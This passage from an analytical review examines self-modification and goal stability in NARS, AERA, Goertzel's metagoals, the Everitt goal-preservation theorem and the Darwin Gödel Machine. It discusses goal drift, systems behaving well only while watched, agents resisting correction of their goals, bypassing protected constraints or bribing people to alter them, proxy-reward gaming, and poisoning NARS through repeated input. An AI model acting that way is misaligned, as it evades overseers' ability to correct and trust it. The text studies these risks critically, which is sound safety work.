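Wang assumes that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or resources for the problems it faces. Wang, Li and Hammer (2018) break this assumption into three conditions in *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can deal with problems of any kind). First, the system has a fixed amount of processing power and memory. Second, problems can arrive at any moment, and a late answer may be worth less. Third, the input can be anything the system's language can express, so new information may contradict old.

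Under these conditions, no belief about the world can be an axiom, because the next input may count against it. Wang (2025), in *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, gives this as the reason for the name "non-axiomatic". Beliefs in NARS summarise the system's experience, and each has a truth value that records how much evidence supports it.

Wang (2012), in a draft of the book *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, builds the truth value from two amounts. Let w+ be the amount of evidence for a statement, and let w be all the evidence, for and against. The truth value is a pair of numbers, frequency f and confidence c:

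f = w+ / w

c = w / (w + k)

Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the statement. Confidence is the amount of evidence the system already has as a share of the total it would have after k more pieces. With the constant k at its usual value of 1, one observation gives a confidence of 0.5, nine give 0.9 and 99 give 0.99. No finite amount of evidence gives a confidence of 1, so every belief remains open to revision.

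High confidence means only that the next observation will not move the frequency far; the frequency may still be far from the true rate. In one of Wang's examples, the statement that penguins are birds has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.80, which corresponds to four pieces of evidence, three of them favourable. One more piece can move the frequency no lower than 3/5 and no higher than 4/5.

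Each rule of inference has a formula that gives the truth value of its conclusion. If the premises of a deduction have frequencies f1 and f2 and confidences c1 and c2, the conclusion has frequency f1 × f2 and confidence f1 × f2 × c1 × c2. Long arguments therefore become weak, unlike formal proofs, in which every line is as certain as the first. If every premise has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, the conclusion of a chain of ten deductions has a confidence of only about 0.31.

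### Pooling evidence and counting it once

Suppose NARS has to judge whether a valve closes on command. In one set of trials the valve closed 9 times out of 10, and in another it closed once out of 5. The first set gives the claim a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11 (0.909), and the second gives it a frequency of 0.2 and a confidence of 5/6 (0.833). A classical reasoner that had to record each result as yes or no would hold both the claim and its negation, and by the principle of explosion it could derive any statement.

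NARS applies its revision rule instead, which adds up the evidence:

w+ = 9 + 1 = 10

w = 10 + 5 = 15

f = 10/15 = 0.667

c = 15/16 = 0.938

The pooled confidence is higher than either original one, even though the two sets of trials disagree. This is correct by Wang's definition, since confidence measures the amount of evidence and not how well it agrees, but an operator could easily misread it. The pooled value does not show whether the valve fails at random or only in cold weather, which would call for different repairs. NARS does not delete the two original judgements immediately, but it usually gives the pooled one more attention because its confidence is higher.

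A conflict of this kind also affects only related beliefs. Most rules of inference in NARS combine two premises that share a term, so a conclusion always concerns something the premises were about. Explosion requires introducing an unrelated statement, which NARS cannot do. In Wang's example, conflicting evidence about whether birds can swim may leave the system unsure about robins, but it does not affect the belief that water is liquid.

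According to the Dutch book argument, a standard argument in probability theory, anyone whose degrees of belief are inconsistent can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Wang accepts this, but replies that the argument is a reason to want consistency, not proof that a system with limited knowledge can always achieve it. That is a fair description of such systems, but the loss is still possible, so someone who knew about a conflict in the system's beliefs might exploit it.

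The revision rule is valid only if the two bodies of evidence are separate. If the system pooled its new judgement about the valve with the first set of trials again, it would count 19 favourable results out of 25, and after another round 28 out of 35. The frequency would rise from 0.667 to 0.76 and then 0.80 without any new trials. To prevent this, NARS stores with each belief a list of the inputs it came from. When two lists overlap, NARS uses the choice rule, which keeps the judgement with the higher confidence instead of pooling the evidence.

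Because memory is finite, the lists have a maximum length, and NARS drops entries from long ones. Wang acknowledges that the system may then count old evidence twice, though only when the common source lies many steps back. Repeated input exposes a simpler weakness. If a user enters a statement without a truth value, NARS assigns it a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9, the same as for nine favourable observations. It also counts each entry as separate evidence, even when the wording is identical, so someone who entered a false statement ten times would give it the weight of 90 observations.

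### How goals multiply and conflict

NARS handles goals with the same machinery it uses for beliefs. Wang introduces a virtual statement D to represent the system's overall desired state. The desire-value of an event S is the truth value of "if S, then D". If the system has the goal Q and believes that P leads to Q, it can derive P as a new goal and calculate P's desire-value from that belief and the original goal.

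NARS may derive a new goal from a weak belief. In a demonstration by Wang and colleagues, NARS is told that Michael sells a car and then that Michael gets rich. It concludes, with a confidence of 0.31, that selling a car makes a person rich. Given the goal of being rich, it then derives the goal of selling a car, with a confidence of 0.28. Later cases of people who sold cars and stayed poor would correct the mistake, but NARS may act before it receives them.

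A derived goal does not lead directly to action. NARS first combines all the desire-values it has calculated for the event, again by adding up evidence. It then pursues the event only if

p × (d − 0.5) > t

where p is the expected plausibility of achieving the event, d is its expected desirability, and t is a fixed threshold that sets how cautious the system is. The expected desirability combines the two parts of the desire-value: d = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5.

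For example, a hospital robot may have two given goals, to deliver medicines quickly and to help patients reach their treatment. It learns that an empty lift speeds up deliveries, and derives the goal of keeping other people out of the lift. Suppose this goal has a desire-value with frequency 0.9 and confidence 0.8, so d is 0.82. If p is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.288 and the robot starts to block the lift. The goal of helping patients gives keeping people out a frequency of 0.1, also with confidence 0.8. When the robot pools the two values, the frequency is 0.5, d is 0.5, and the left-hand side is zero. So the robot doesn't block the lift if it considers both goals, but a system with limited time cannot consider every goal before every action.

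The two goals given to the robot were consistent with each other. Wang and Hammer explain in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* that conflict arises because the system derives each new goal as a means to one existing goal, without working out its effect on the others.

Derived goals can also outlast their purpose, a form of goal drift that can occur without any fault in the code. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* calls this goal alienation. NARS does not keep a permanent record of which goal came from which, and it processes a derived goal independently of its parent. The hospital robot might go on guarding the lift after the deliveries have moved to another building. A derived goal can even block its parent, for instance if the robot keeps the lift so clear that it cannot use the lift itself.

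Wang considers letting the system derive only goals that provably agree with the original ones, but rejects the idea because the result would be a conventional computer that does literally what users ask. He adds that alienation has produced much of what people value in themselves, such as making music for pleasure, which may once have served a practical purpose. *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012) proposes that designers let dangerous goals form but prevent them from becoming dominant, as most people do with their own. But dominance in NARS depends on priorities and desire-values that change with experience. Wang describes how the system balances its goals, but he gives no limit that a dangerous goal could never exceed.

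### What the system can change in itself

NARS modifies itself continually, if self-modification includes changes to memory and goals. Wang and colleagues describe how it reorganises its knowledge, skills and motivation through experience. It can build a new skill by joining simple operations into a longer one and storing the result. Users can also connect new tools while it is running.

NARS can also change through mental operations, which act on its own reasoning. According to *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a programming language for NARS agents, the logic has nine levels, and self-monitoring belongs to the ninth. Wang lists 21 candidate operations for this level. "Doubt" lowers the confidence of a belief, "hesitate" does the same for a goal, "remind" activates a concept, and "want" turns a statement into a goal. "Doubt" fills a gap because the revision rule can only raise confidence,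 so it cannot withdraw trust from a bad source.

The system has to learn from experience when to use these operations, which creates a risk that Wang does not discuss. If a robot satisfies its goals better whenever it doubts a warning, it could learn to doubt warnings the way it learns any other useful habit.

The grammar of the system's language, its rules of inference, its basic routines for memory and control, and its set of mental operations stay fixed for its whole life. Wang considered letting NARS operate on all of its internal activity but decided against it because it would be dangerous and too complicated. He argues that a system with insufficient knowledge cannot restrict itself to beneficial changes, and names Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as a design that assumes it can. Wang and colleagues add that such designs also assume enough computing power to work out the consequences of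 a rewrite, and call both assumptions unrealistic.

The fixed part of NARS is a protected layer that gives assurance about how the system reasons. For instance, NARS cannot rewrite the revision rule to count convenient evidence twice. But its goals are outside this layer and can change without the justification that a Gödel machine would need. The protection also depends on what people connect to the system, because a tool that could edit NARS's own program files would let it change the fixed part.

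### The light and the button

A mistake in the protected layer is harder to correct than a mistaken belief, because learning cannot reach it. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, published in July, found a problem of this kind in the way NARS designers have usually written the instruction to avoid something. In Xu's example, a system can press a button, and a light is sometimes on. It has two beliefs, both with a confidence of 0.99:

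- If the light is on and the system presses the button, it gets hurt (frequency 0.7).
- If the system presses the button, it does not get hurt (frequency 0.9).

The system can correctly believe both that pressing the button is usually safe and that pressing it with the light on usually leads to harm. Suppose it has pressed the button 100 times, 10 of them with the light on. It got hurt in 7 of those 10 presses and in 3 of the other 90, so 90 of the 100 presses were harmless.

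The designers want the system to avoid being hurt. It should never press when the light is on, and it has no reason to press when the light is off. But "avoid being hurt" is usually written as the goal "not hurt", and the following steps lead to different behaviour.

1. Pressing usually leads to "not hurt", so NARS derives pressing as a means to its goal. The frequency is 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9.
2. The light comes on. Pressing now tends to lead to harm, which gives the system a reason not to press, with a frequency of about 0.7.
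3. Since 0.9 is greater than 0.7, the reason to press is stronger, and the system may press.

With the light off, only step 1 applies, so the system presses for no benefit. Xu derives this on paper, and an implementation that gave priority to the more specific belief might not press under the light, but it would still press in the dark. More experience would not help, because both beliefs are already accurate.

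Xu traces the fault to an ambiguity in the goal "not hurt". It can mean that the absence of harm is an event to bring about, so any action followed by no harm looks like a way to achieve it. It can also mean that harm is an event to avoid, which gives no reason to do something just because it is harmless. Since most actions are followed by no harm, the first reading gives a system told to avoid harm a reason to perform nearly all of them.

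The convention appears in earlier work on NARS. In a demonstration by Wang and colleagues, the system receives the goal of not being hurt and the information that running from a nearby wolf leads to not being hurt, so it runs. The input that led to this decision did not include the fact that staying near a wolf is dangerous. The decision looks right because people already know this, but the system would also have run from a sheep if it had received the same information about one.

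To fix this, Xu adds a separate kind of sentence for things to avoid, the anti-goal. An event is an anti-goal to the extent that it leads to the opposite of the desired state D. If A leads to C and C is an anti-goal, then A becomes an anti-goal too. Pressing under the light leads to harm, so pressing becomes an anti-goal. The other belief, that pressing is usually harmless, no longer supports any action.

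Xu adds a mental operation called "prevent" for cases where the system must act to avoid harm. If harm is an anti-goal, preventing harm becomes a goal. To conclude that an action prevents something, the system needs evidence of what happens both with and without the action. For example, it can conclude that a fan prevents overheating if, on hot days, the machine stays cool with the fan on and overheats with it off.

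Xu built a minimal system to check four cases, all with the light on.

| What pressing does | Instruction | What the system derived | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings food | Get food | Pressing is a goal | Pressed |
| Causes harm | Avoid harm | Pressing is an anti-goal | Did not press |
| Stops harm that would otherwise come | Avoid harm | Pressing is a goal | Pressed |
| Stops food that would otherwise come | Get food | Pressing is an anti-goal | Did not press |

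Each run lasted 160 cycles. For the first 80, the system tried both pressing and not pressing the button, and for the rest it followed the goals it had derived. An external score added a point for food and subtracted one for harm. After the trial phase, the score kept rising in the two food cases and almost stopped falling in the two harm cases. The system had to incur harm during the trial phase to learn what to avoid, which is acceptable in a button simulation but would not be if the system were choosing drug doses.

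The cases confirm that the new rules produce the intended behaviour in the simplest situations. In all four, the effect of pressing was perfectly regular, so none reproduced the original problem, where a frequency of 0.7 competes with one of 0.9. Xu describes them as a check of the theory, not a test of a full NARS.

Xu contrasts NARS with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected reward. If every available action has a negative expected reward, such an agent still takes the least bad one. NARS acts only when an action has enough support, and otherwise does nothing. Doing nothing is a sensible default where inaction is safe, as with the button, but it would not suit a system steering a car.

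### Wang and Muehlhauser on guaranteed safety

In April 2012, Wang discussed these matters by letter with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). Muehlhauser wanted AI safety research to speed up and capabilities research to slow down, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), Wang replied that nobody can guarantee the safety of an adaptive system.

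Wang gave several reasons why designers cannot guarantee how an adaptive system will behave. Its goals come from both its designers and its experience, and the designers cannot control all of that experience. People also disagree about what the goals should be. Even a system with ideal goals can do harm in an unfamiliar situation because it does not know enough. According to Wang, logic and probability theory cannot provide the guarantee, since only theorems have proofs, and a claim about how a system will behave in the world is an empirical conclusion. Designers might get a guarantee by keeping the system's goals, knowledge and resources fixed, but Wang thinks the result would be an ordinary computer, not an intelligent system.

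The point about ignorance is the most convincing because it does not depend on how NARS works, and it applies equally to the controller that had the wrong volume for its tank. But it rules out only a guarantee that the system will never cause harm. Designers can still seek narrower protections, such as the physical limit on a pump's flow, which holds however the controller's goals develop. Wang's own design is adaptive even though its rules of inference are fixed, so fixing some parts of a system does not turn it into an ordinary computer. He is right that nobody can fix everything, but this does not settle how much a designer could usefully fix.

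Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI would adapt the goals it pursues as means to other goals, but he expected it to protect its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. He relied on *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Muehlhauser added that people who knew an AGI's final goals could then be confident about the outcome without predicting each action, just as they could be confident that Deep Blue would win a chess game without predicting its moves.

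This argument assumes an agent that has identifiable final goals, notices that they may change, and can do something about it. NARS fits this description poorly. It treats given and derived goals alike, forgets which goals it derived from which, and changes its goals through routine processing rather than through a decision it could refuse to make. It might derive the goal of protecting another goal, but this new goal would compete with the others and could also fade.

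A more capable system might still come to protect whatever goals it had at the time, which might already have diverged from what its designers intended. This would be a problem for both Muehlhauser and Wang. Muehlhauser worried that nobody knows how to specify the right goals, and he did not claim that stable goals would be good ones. Wang relies on education, which works only while the system remains open to correction, so its teachers would have to succeed before it began to resist changes to its goals.

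Wang and Muehlhauser also disagreed about what to do if safety cannot be guaranteed. Wang compared AI designers to parents, who cannot ensure that their children will never become criminals. He saw no evidence that would justify asking other researchers to slow down, and thought that banning research over imaginary risks does as much damage as risky research. Muehlhauser asked whether he would apply the same principle to experiments that make bird flu more deadly. One reader of the dialogue objected that if making an AGI safe is like raising a child, but with much more uncertainty about the outcome, then Wang has given a reason not to fund capabilities research.

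The objection is a good one. Because no guarantee is possible, waiting for one is pointless, but going ahead may still be unwise. Parents accept the risk because a child has familiar drives and limited strength, and an AGI may have neither. Still, people build bridges and approve medicines without proof that they will never cause harm. The decision depends on how much damage a system could do and whether anyone could stop it in time, and Wang and Muehlhauser estimated neither.

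Wang also held that nobody can learn to make an AGI safe before knowing how to build one, while Muehlhauser thought that most open problems in AI safety did not need such knowledge. Xu's paradox gives some support to each view. Xu found a dangerous flaw by analysis, without an advanced system to experiment on, but needed the exact rules of one particular design to find it.

### Education as a safety measure

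Instead of a guarantee, Wang proposes education, by which he means controlling what the system experiences, especially early on. *A General Theory of Intelligence* divides the life of a NARS system into stages. The system begins with the fixed core, the operations it can carry out, and an initial memory, which may be empty. Teachers then control its experience until it is mature enough to release into an environment where nobody controls what it experiences. They can also copy the memory of a well-educated system into a new one. This makes education easier for machines than for children, but it also copies any unnoticed fault.

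Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015), in *Safe Baby AGI*, turned this into a proposal for AGI in general. (Thórisson also led work on AERA, another system that learns with limited knowledge and resources.) They agree that mathematical guarantees are impossible for a fallible system in an unknown environment. But they expect any practical AGI to start like a baby, with little knowledge and few resources, so its developers can confine it, keep it in a virtual world, monitor it and reset it. The developers let it grow only as far as they are comfortable with, study its behavior, and improve the design before going further. Meanwhile, they teach it peaceful ways to achieve its goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships.

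The proposal assumes that early systems can't deceive their developers or hide how intelligent they are, and that no system goes from harmless to dangerous in a single step, so there is always time to intervene. If both assumptions are true, stopping when developers become uncomfortable is a workable rule. But the rule matters most at the later stages, when a system may have learned to behave well only while people watch, and developers would feel comfortable for the wrong reason. Bieger and colleagues offer no test for when the first assumption stops being true.

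AI has also not developed from a baby-like state in the way Bieger and colleagues expected. They propose holding back steps that could let a system acquire vast amounts of knowledge, such as learning to read and gaining access to the internet. Developers instead start by training language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and teach the models how to behave only after the stage that Bieger and colleagues considered safest has passed.

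NARS treats a lesson only as evidence. Suppose a teacher tells the system once that entering a certain room leads to an accident. With the default truth value, this counts as nine observations. If the system later enters the room ten times and nothing happens, the belief's frequency falls to 9/19, or 0.47, and it no longer supports staying out. Repeating the lesson gives it more weight but never brings its confidence to 1. Being open to revision is appropriate if the lesson was wrong, but ten uneventful visits are a poor reason to abandon a lesson about a rare but fatal accident.

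Bieger and colleagues deliberately leave human misuse out of their discussion. This is a serious omission for a method based on education, because a system that forms its goals from experience can learn them from anyone who controls that experience, including someone who wants it to do harm.

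## AERA and metagoals: self-modification limited by tests and goal constraints

NARS cannot rewrite its rules of inference, but it has no firm limits on how its goals develop. Other designers of general AI, who also do not require proof before a system changes itself, have tried to limit the changes. AERA (the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) tests small changes and removes those that fail. A later proposal would give a system metagoals, which are goals about how far and how fast its other goals may change.

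### How AERA changes itself

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) presents AERA as a controller for machinery such as robots and power grids. It adopts Wang's assumption that a system never has enough knowledge or resources. Schmidhuber, who invented the Gödel machine, is a co-author.

AERA's knowledge consists mainly of models, small pieces of code that link one pattern of events to another. For example, a model might link "the heater comes on" to "the room gets warmer". If AERA observes the heater coming on, the model predicts warmth. If AERA's goal is to warm the room, the same model produces the subgoal of turning on the heater. Chains of models lead from general goals down to motor commands, so adding or deleting a model changes what the system does.

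AERA builds new models when a prediction fails or when it reaches a goal in a way it had not predicted. It reviews recent inputs, discards those its existing models have already used, and makes a candidate model from each of the rest, guided only by a rule of thumb that earlier events cause later ones. Nivel and colleagues describe this as closer to guessing than to proving, so many of the candidates are likely to be bad.

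Each model has a reliability score:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

This equals frequency times confidence in NARS. AERA adds new models freely because an untested model has little influence compared with an established one. If a model's reliability falls below a threshold, AERA stops using it but keeps checking its predictions silently, and restores it if its reliability recovers. Below a lower threshold, AERA deletes the model.

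A long record of correct predictions could keep a model from being suspended after it has become wrong. A model with 990 correct predictions out of 999 has a reliability of 0.99, and it would have to fail 981 times in a row to drop below 0.5. AERA therefore scales long records down to a fixed number of trials when it decides whether to suspend a model.

Nivel and colleagues illustrate the process with a system whose goal is to reach Reykjavik University and whose first model predicts that every bus goes there. Two yellow number 19 buses with different number plates do go there, but a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 do not. AERA keeps the original model and adds others that restrict when it applies. One allows use of the original model for any yellow number 19, whatever the plate. Another blocks its use for yellow buses in general, and a third lifts that block for the number 19. Later journeys determine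 which of these models AERA keeps.

Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a talk with the same title as the AERA report, condenses the method into five rules. Changes should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. He describes the result as backward-looking "proof" of improvement, which is fair if "proof" is not taken literally. Deleting a model does not undo what the system did while using it. For example, a controller might learn which valve to leave shut only after causing a flood. The method therefore suits errors that are frequent and do little harm.

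### What the designers fix

AERA cannot rewrite its executive, the program that runs the models and contains the algorithms for building and judging them. Designers also supply top-level goals, called drives, which may express constraints. Nivel and colleagues do not let the system rewrite how it manages these drives, because it might then escape the constraints.

Some drives concern states that no sensor can measure, such as "keep operating successfully". The designers therefore write models that connect each drive to something observable. In AERA's main experiments, an interviewer counted as pleased after saying "thank you" or asking another question. The system is then scored on these signs instead of the true goal. If it found a way to get thanked for useless answers, it would satisfy the drive, and experience would strengthen the habit.

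AERA handles conflicts between goals more carefully than NARS. Before it commits to a subgoal, it simulates achieving it and predicts the consequences. If the subgoal would make a more valuable goal fail, AERA drops it. The hospital robot could predict that blocking the lift would keep patients from their treatment. But a goal's value in this comparison depends on its urgency and how likely AERA is to achieve it, so an urgent delivery might outweigh the patients' treatment. The simulation also runs only as long as time allows.

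The protected layer has another gap, because AERA could leave a constraint's wording intact while giving it less and less attention. The executive makes some of its own settings adjustable through commands. An overloaded system may change some of these, including the thresholds for suspending and deleting models, and may also lower the priority of some drives. Nivel and colleagues implemented this kind of self-control but did not use it in their experiments, so their results don't show whether it is safe.

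In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) treat AERA as a proof of concept for a wider class they call experience-based AI. They concede that a system unable to delete a drive might still bypass it, for instance by operating on its own hardware, and that careful programming cannot prevent this. They propose testing, while the system is still growing, whether it understands its constraints and has come to value them. Like Wang's approach, this relies on education.

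### What AERA learned

Nivel and colleagues tested a prototype called S1 on conversation. Two people talked in a simulated video conference, where each saw the other as an animated figure across a desk with objects on it. S1 received their words, tone of voice and movements as data, and then took the place of one of them.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ask for blocks and balls to be moved, or move them | Hold an interview about recycling everyday objects |
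| Language | A few fixed sentence patterns | 100 words, no grammar supplied |
| Observation | About 2.5 minutes, 17 turns | About 20 hours, 8,000 turns |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

S1 started with basic commands such as "grab" and "release", categories for its sensory data, some models of what the commands do, and a few top-level goals. From observation it learned to take turns, to point while saying "there", and to use "it" for an object already mentioned. It also learned that it could get the other person to move an object by asking.

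In one case, S1 went beyond imitation. It had seen an interviewer interrupt near the end of an interview because time was running out, but it had never seen anyone give long answers to the first questions. When a person deliberately did this, S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted early.

This is good evidence that a system can build useful skills from small, tested changes without proving anything about them, but it is weak evidence about safety. The people in the experiments were two of the developers, who tried to avoid mistakes. Nobody tried to mislead S1 or gave it a reason to break a constraint. AERA also learns only from surprises it can observe, so a harmful side effect that its sensors did not detect would not count against a model. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that the system has difficulty with hidden causes.

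### The case against proofs

*AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016), a Future of Life Institute profile, reports Steunebrink's objections to proof-based self-modification. Proofs rest on idealised assumptions that describe the world and the intended constraints inaccurately and incompletely. Löb's theorem prevents a system from fully trusting its successors. Finding a provably beneficial change takes either tremendous foresight or an impossibly long search. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* adds that a system might perfectly optimise itself towards a utility function that was wrong from the start.

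The objection about search is the most persuasive. AERA generates candidates from events it failed to predict, which takes little computation, while a Gödel machine must find both a rewrite and a proof. The objections about inaccurate descriptions and flawed goals also apply to AERA. Its record of successes covers only the conditions it has encountered, and its protected layer preserves a badly chosen drive just as a Gödel machine preserves a bad utility function.

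Nivel and colleagues admit that AERA's changes would be useless in a deceptive or hostile environment. They could even be harmful, because someone who controlled the inputs could let a model make 99 correct predictions, raising its reliability to 0.99, and then exploit the system's trust in it.

Steunebrink accepts that people will eventually lose direct control of a sufficiently powerful system. Its ethical values must therefore stabilise before it can stop anyone from switching it off. His five rules explain how bad models disappear, but they give no reason to expect the system's values to stabilise.

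### Goals about changing goals

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that protected layers will work for AI at or above the human level, because he expects the modifiable parts to get around the fixed ones. Such a system might also persuade or bribe people to alter its fixed parts. He would rather make the system itself want to manage its goals sensibly.

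His argument starts from the contraction mapping theorem. Take a set of points with a distance d between any two of them, and a function F that sends each point to a point in the same set. Suppose that for some number c below 1, and for every x and y,

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

Then F leaves exactly one point unchanged, and applying F repeatedly from any starting point gives values that approach it. The set must also be complete, which roughly means it has no gaps where the limit should be. For example, F(x) = x/2 + 1 halves all distances. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, approaching 2.

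In Goertzel's use of the theorem, F describes what a stretch of thinking, acting and self-modification does to the system. Because chance plays a part, F acts on the probabilities of the system's possible states, not on a single state. The metagoal tells the system to make each change in its goals smaller than the one before:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N))

Here G(t) is the system's goals at time t, and N is the time between comparisons. If c is 1/2 and the goals first move by 8, the next moves must be less than 4, 2, 1 and so on, so the goals never end up more than 16 from where they began. Goertzel argues that a system pursuing this metagoal will make F a contraction on average. The system should then settle into a stable pattern, although random events will keep changing its goals slightly.

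The argument has a gap here. The metagoal compares successive goals of one system, whereas the theorem compares two different starting points. Suppose every system moves its goals by 8, then 4, then 2, always in the same direction (and, to satisfy the strict inequality, by slightly less each time). A system that starts at 0 settles near 16, and one that starts at 100 settles near 116. Both satisfy the metagoal, but they never get closer together, so F is not a contraction, and where a system's goals settle depends on where they started.

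If F were a contraction, every starting point would lead to the same result, so a system built to help patients and one built to harm them would end up with the same goals if both followed F. The theorem can support the claim that goals eventually stop changing much, but not that they stay close to the original ones. Even though each change is smaller than the last, the total can be large. With c at 0.99 and a first change of 1, it can approach 100.

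### What would have to be true

Goertzel lists seven ways his argument could fail. The system might devote too little effort to the metagoal, or random disturbances might enlarge differences faster than it can reduce them. Rare extreme events could outweigh many small corrections. The system might jump between states, or have several stable sets of goals and move among them. Changes outside the metagoal's scope could gradually weaken its influence.

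The remaining difficulty is how to measure the distance between goals. Under a measure that counts changed words, "keep the lift clear for patients" and "keep the lift clear of patients" would be nearly identical. A useful measure would have to reflect what a system does to pursue its goals, including in untested situations.

Goertzel also considers systems that may change the metagoal and the distance measure. Successive changes to each must then also shrink, as judged by the measure in use before each change. To analyse this case, he imagines a permanent measure that covers goals, metagoals and distance measures, though the system never uses it. Nothing in the argument ensures that a change judged small by the system's current measure is also small by the permanent one.

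A second family of metagoals allows goals to keep changing at a moderate pace. Goertzel uses Schauder's theorem for some of these. Under this theorem, a continuous function from a compact, convex set to itself has at least one fixed point, which the function leaves unchanged. Convexity requires that any mixture of two possible system states also be a possible state. The theorem does not require the function to shrink distances, but it does not guarantee a unique fixed point or provide a simple way to find one. Limiting how fast goals change also does not limit how far they can move over time, since goals that may move one unit a week can be 52 units from where they started after a year.

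Goertzel suggests that a practical system might combine several metagoals and switch among them. If it could neither survive nor grow under any of these limits, it could set them aside and modify itself more adventurously. That would remove the protection when the system was under the greatest pressure. He offers no guarantee and says he only sketches his proofs. The metagoals are best read as a way to make goal stability more likely, though there is no estimate yet of how much more likely.

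Later designs put similar ideas into more conventional forms. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes five layers of goals, topped by a safety constitution that the agent cannot change. Lower layers may narrow the higher ones but not override them. An agent may adopt a new subgoal on its own only if the subgoal adds no permissions, has measurable success criteria, has a time or budget limit, and is reversible. *SAHOO* (2026) measures changes over repeated self-improvement with a Goal Drift Index that combines several signals, and it learns its alarm thresholds during a calibration phase. Both still need a good measure of what counts as a change in goals.

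### When an agent has reason to keep its goals

A metagoal would be unnecessary if an agent already had a reason to protect its goals, as Muehlhauser expected in his exchange with Wang. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove that whether an agent has such a reason depends on how it values the future. In their model, each action affects the world and also selects the agent's next policy or utility function.

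In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. The agent expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it keeps its current utility function, but only 5 with the replacement, which gives it no reason to win. How it evaluates the change depends on which of three kinds of value function it uses.

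| Value function | Goals used to judge the future | Behaviour assumed in the future | Value of no change | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have then | Present or changed | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | Present | Changed | 60 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goals because its later self will rate every game as perfect. The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting them because it assumes that it will keep playing as before, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent does not rewrite its goals, because it uses its current goals to judge the careless chess that would result.

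Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, in the situations the agent actually reaches. At each step, an optimal agent counts the effects of its next policy when it chooses an action, so it avoids actions that would lead it to adopt a worse policy. Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, which matters more for safety because a designer cannot choose which one the agent will follow.

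Goal preservation is a problem if the designers got the original utility function wrong, because a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent meant to learn its values gradually may also rewrite itself to stop learning. The theorem does not rule out an agent tampering with its inputs, for example by altering the chess program so that it reports wins.

### The assumptions that AERA and NARS break

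The theorem requires an agent that chooses optimally and knows what each self-modification will do. NARS and AERA cannot choose optimally, because both act before considering everything relevant, and AERA cancels low-priority work when time runs short. AERA also adds models in response to past surprises, without working out how they will affect its later choices. In this respect it resembles the ignorant agent, although the low initial reliability of new models limits the damage.

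Everitt and colleagues further assume that the agent's modifications can affect what it observes only through its actions in the world. AERA breaks this assumption by design, since it records its own operation and takes the record as input. Everitt and colleagues also give the agent a single utility function and a single probability distribution over what it will observe. NARS has many competing goals whose strength changes with experience, and its conflicting beliefs need not fit any one distribution.

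*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the theorem fails for agents with bounded rationality. It examines agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal action, have slightly wrong values or an inaccurate model of the environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate. When such agents can modify themselves, their performance may deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that began with the right goals may gradually lose them.

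AERA and NARS have at least two of these imperfections, since they choose suboptimally and their knowledge of the world is inaccurate. Both have some defence because experience can correct a false prediction about the world, but it does not correct a drive that was wrong from the start. Goertzel's proposal depends even more on foresight, because a system can obey his metagoal only if it can estimate how much its goals will change in its next version.

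The question is still open for current systems. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the theorems on goal preservation as conditional results about idealised agents. It adds that when a system revises the mechanism that selects its successors, any guarantee for the old mechanism must be rechecked.

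## The Darwin Gödel Machine: changes accepted on test scores

Unlike AERA, which adds small models to a program that it cannot rewrite, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the program itself and uses programming tests to find out which rewrites helped. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took the name and the aim from Schmidhuber but dropped the requirement for proof, because they think that in practice nobody can prove that a change to such a system is beneficial. Even a change that seems certain to help a coding agent, such as adding a tool for running tests, may confuse the language model that has to use it.

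A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model its tools, instructions and working method. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call this code the scaffold and note that changes to it are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model's parameters. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only its scaffold. It started as a single agent with two tools, one for running commands and one that could only view or overwrite entire files.

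### One cycle

The system keeps an archive of its working versions, which at first holds only the original agent. In the main experiment, a cycle ran as follows:

1. The search procedure draws a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
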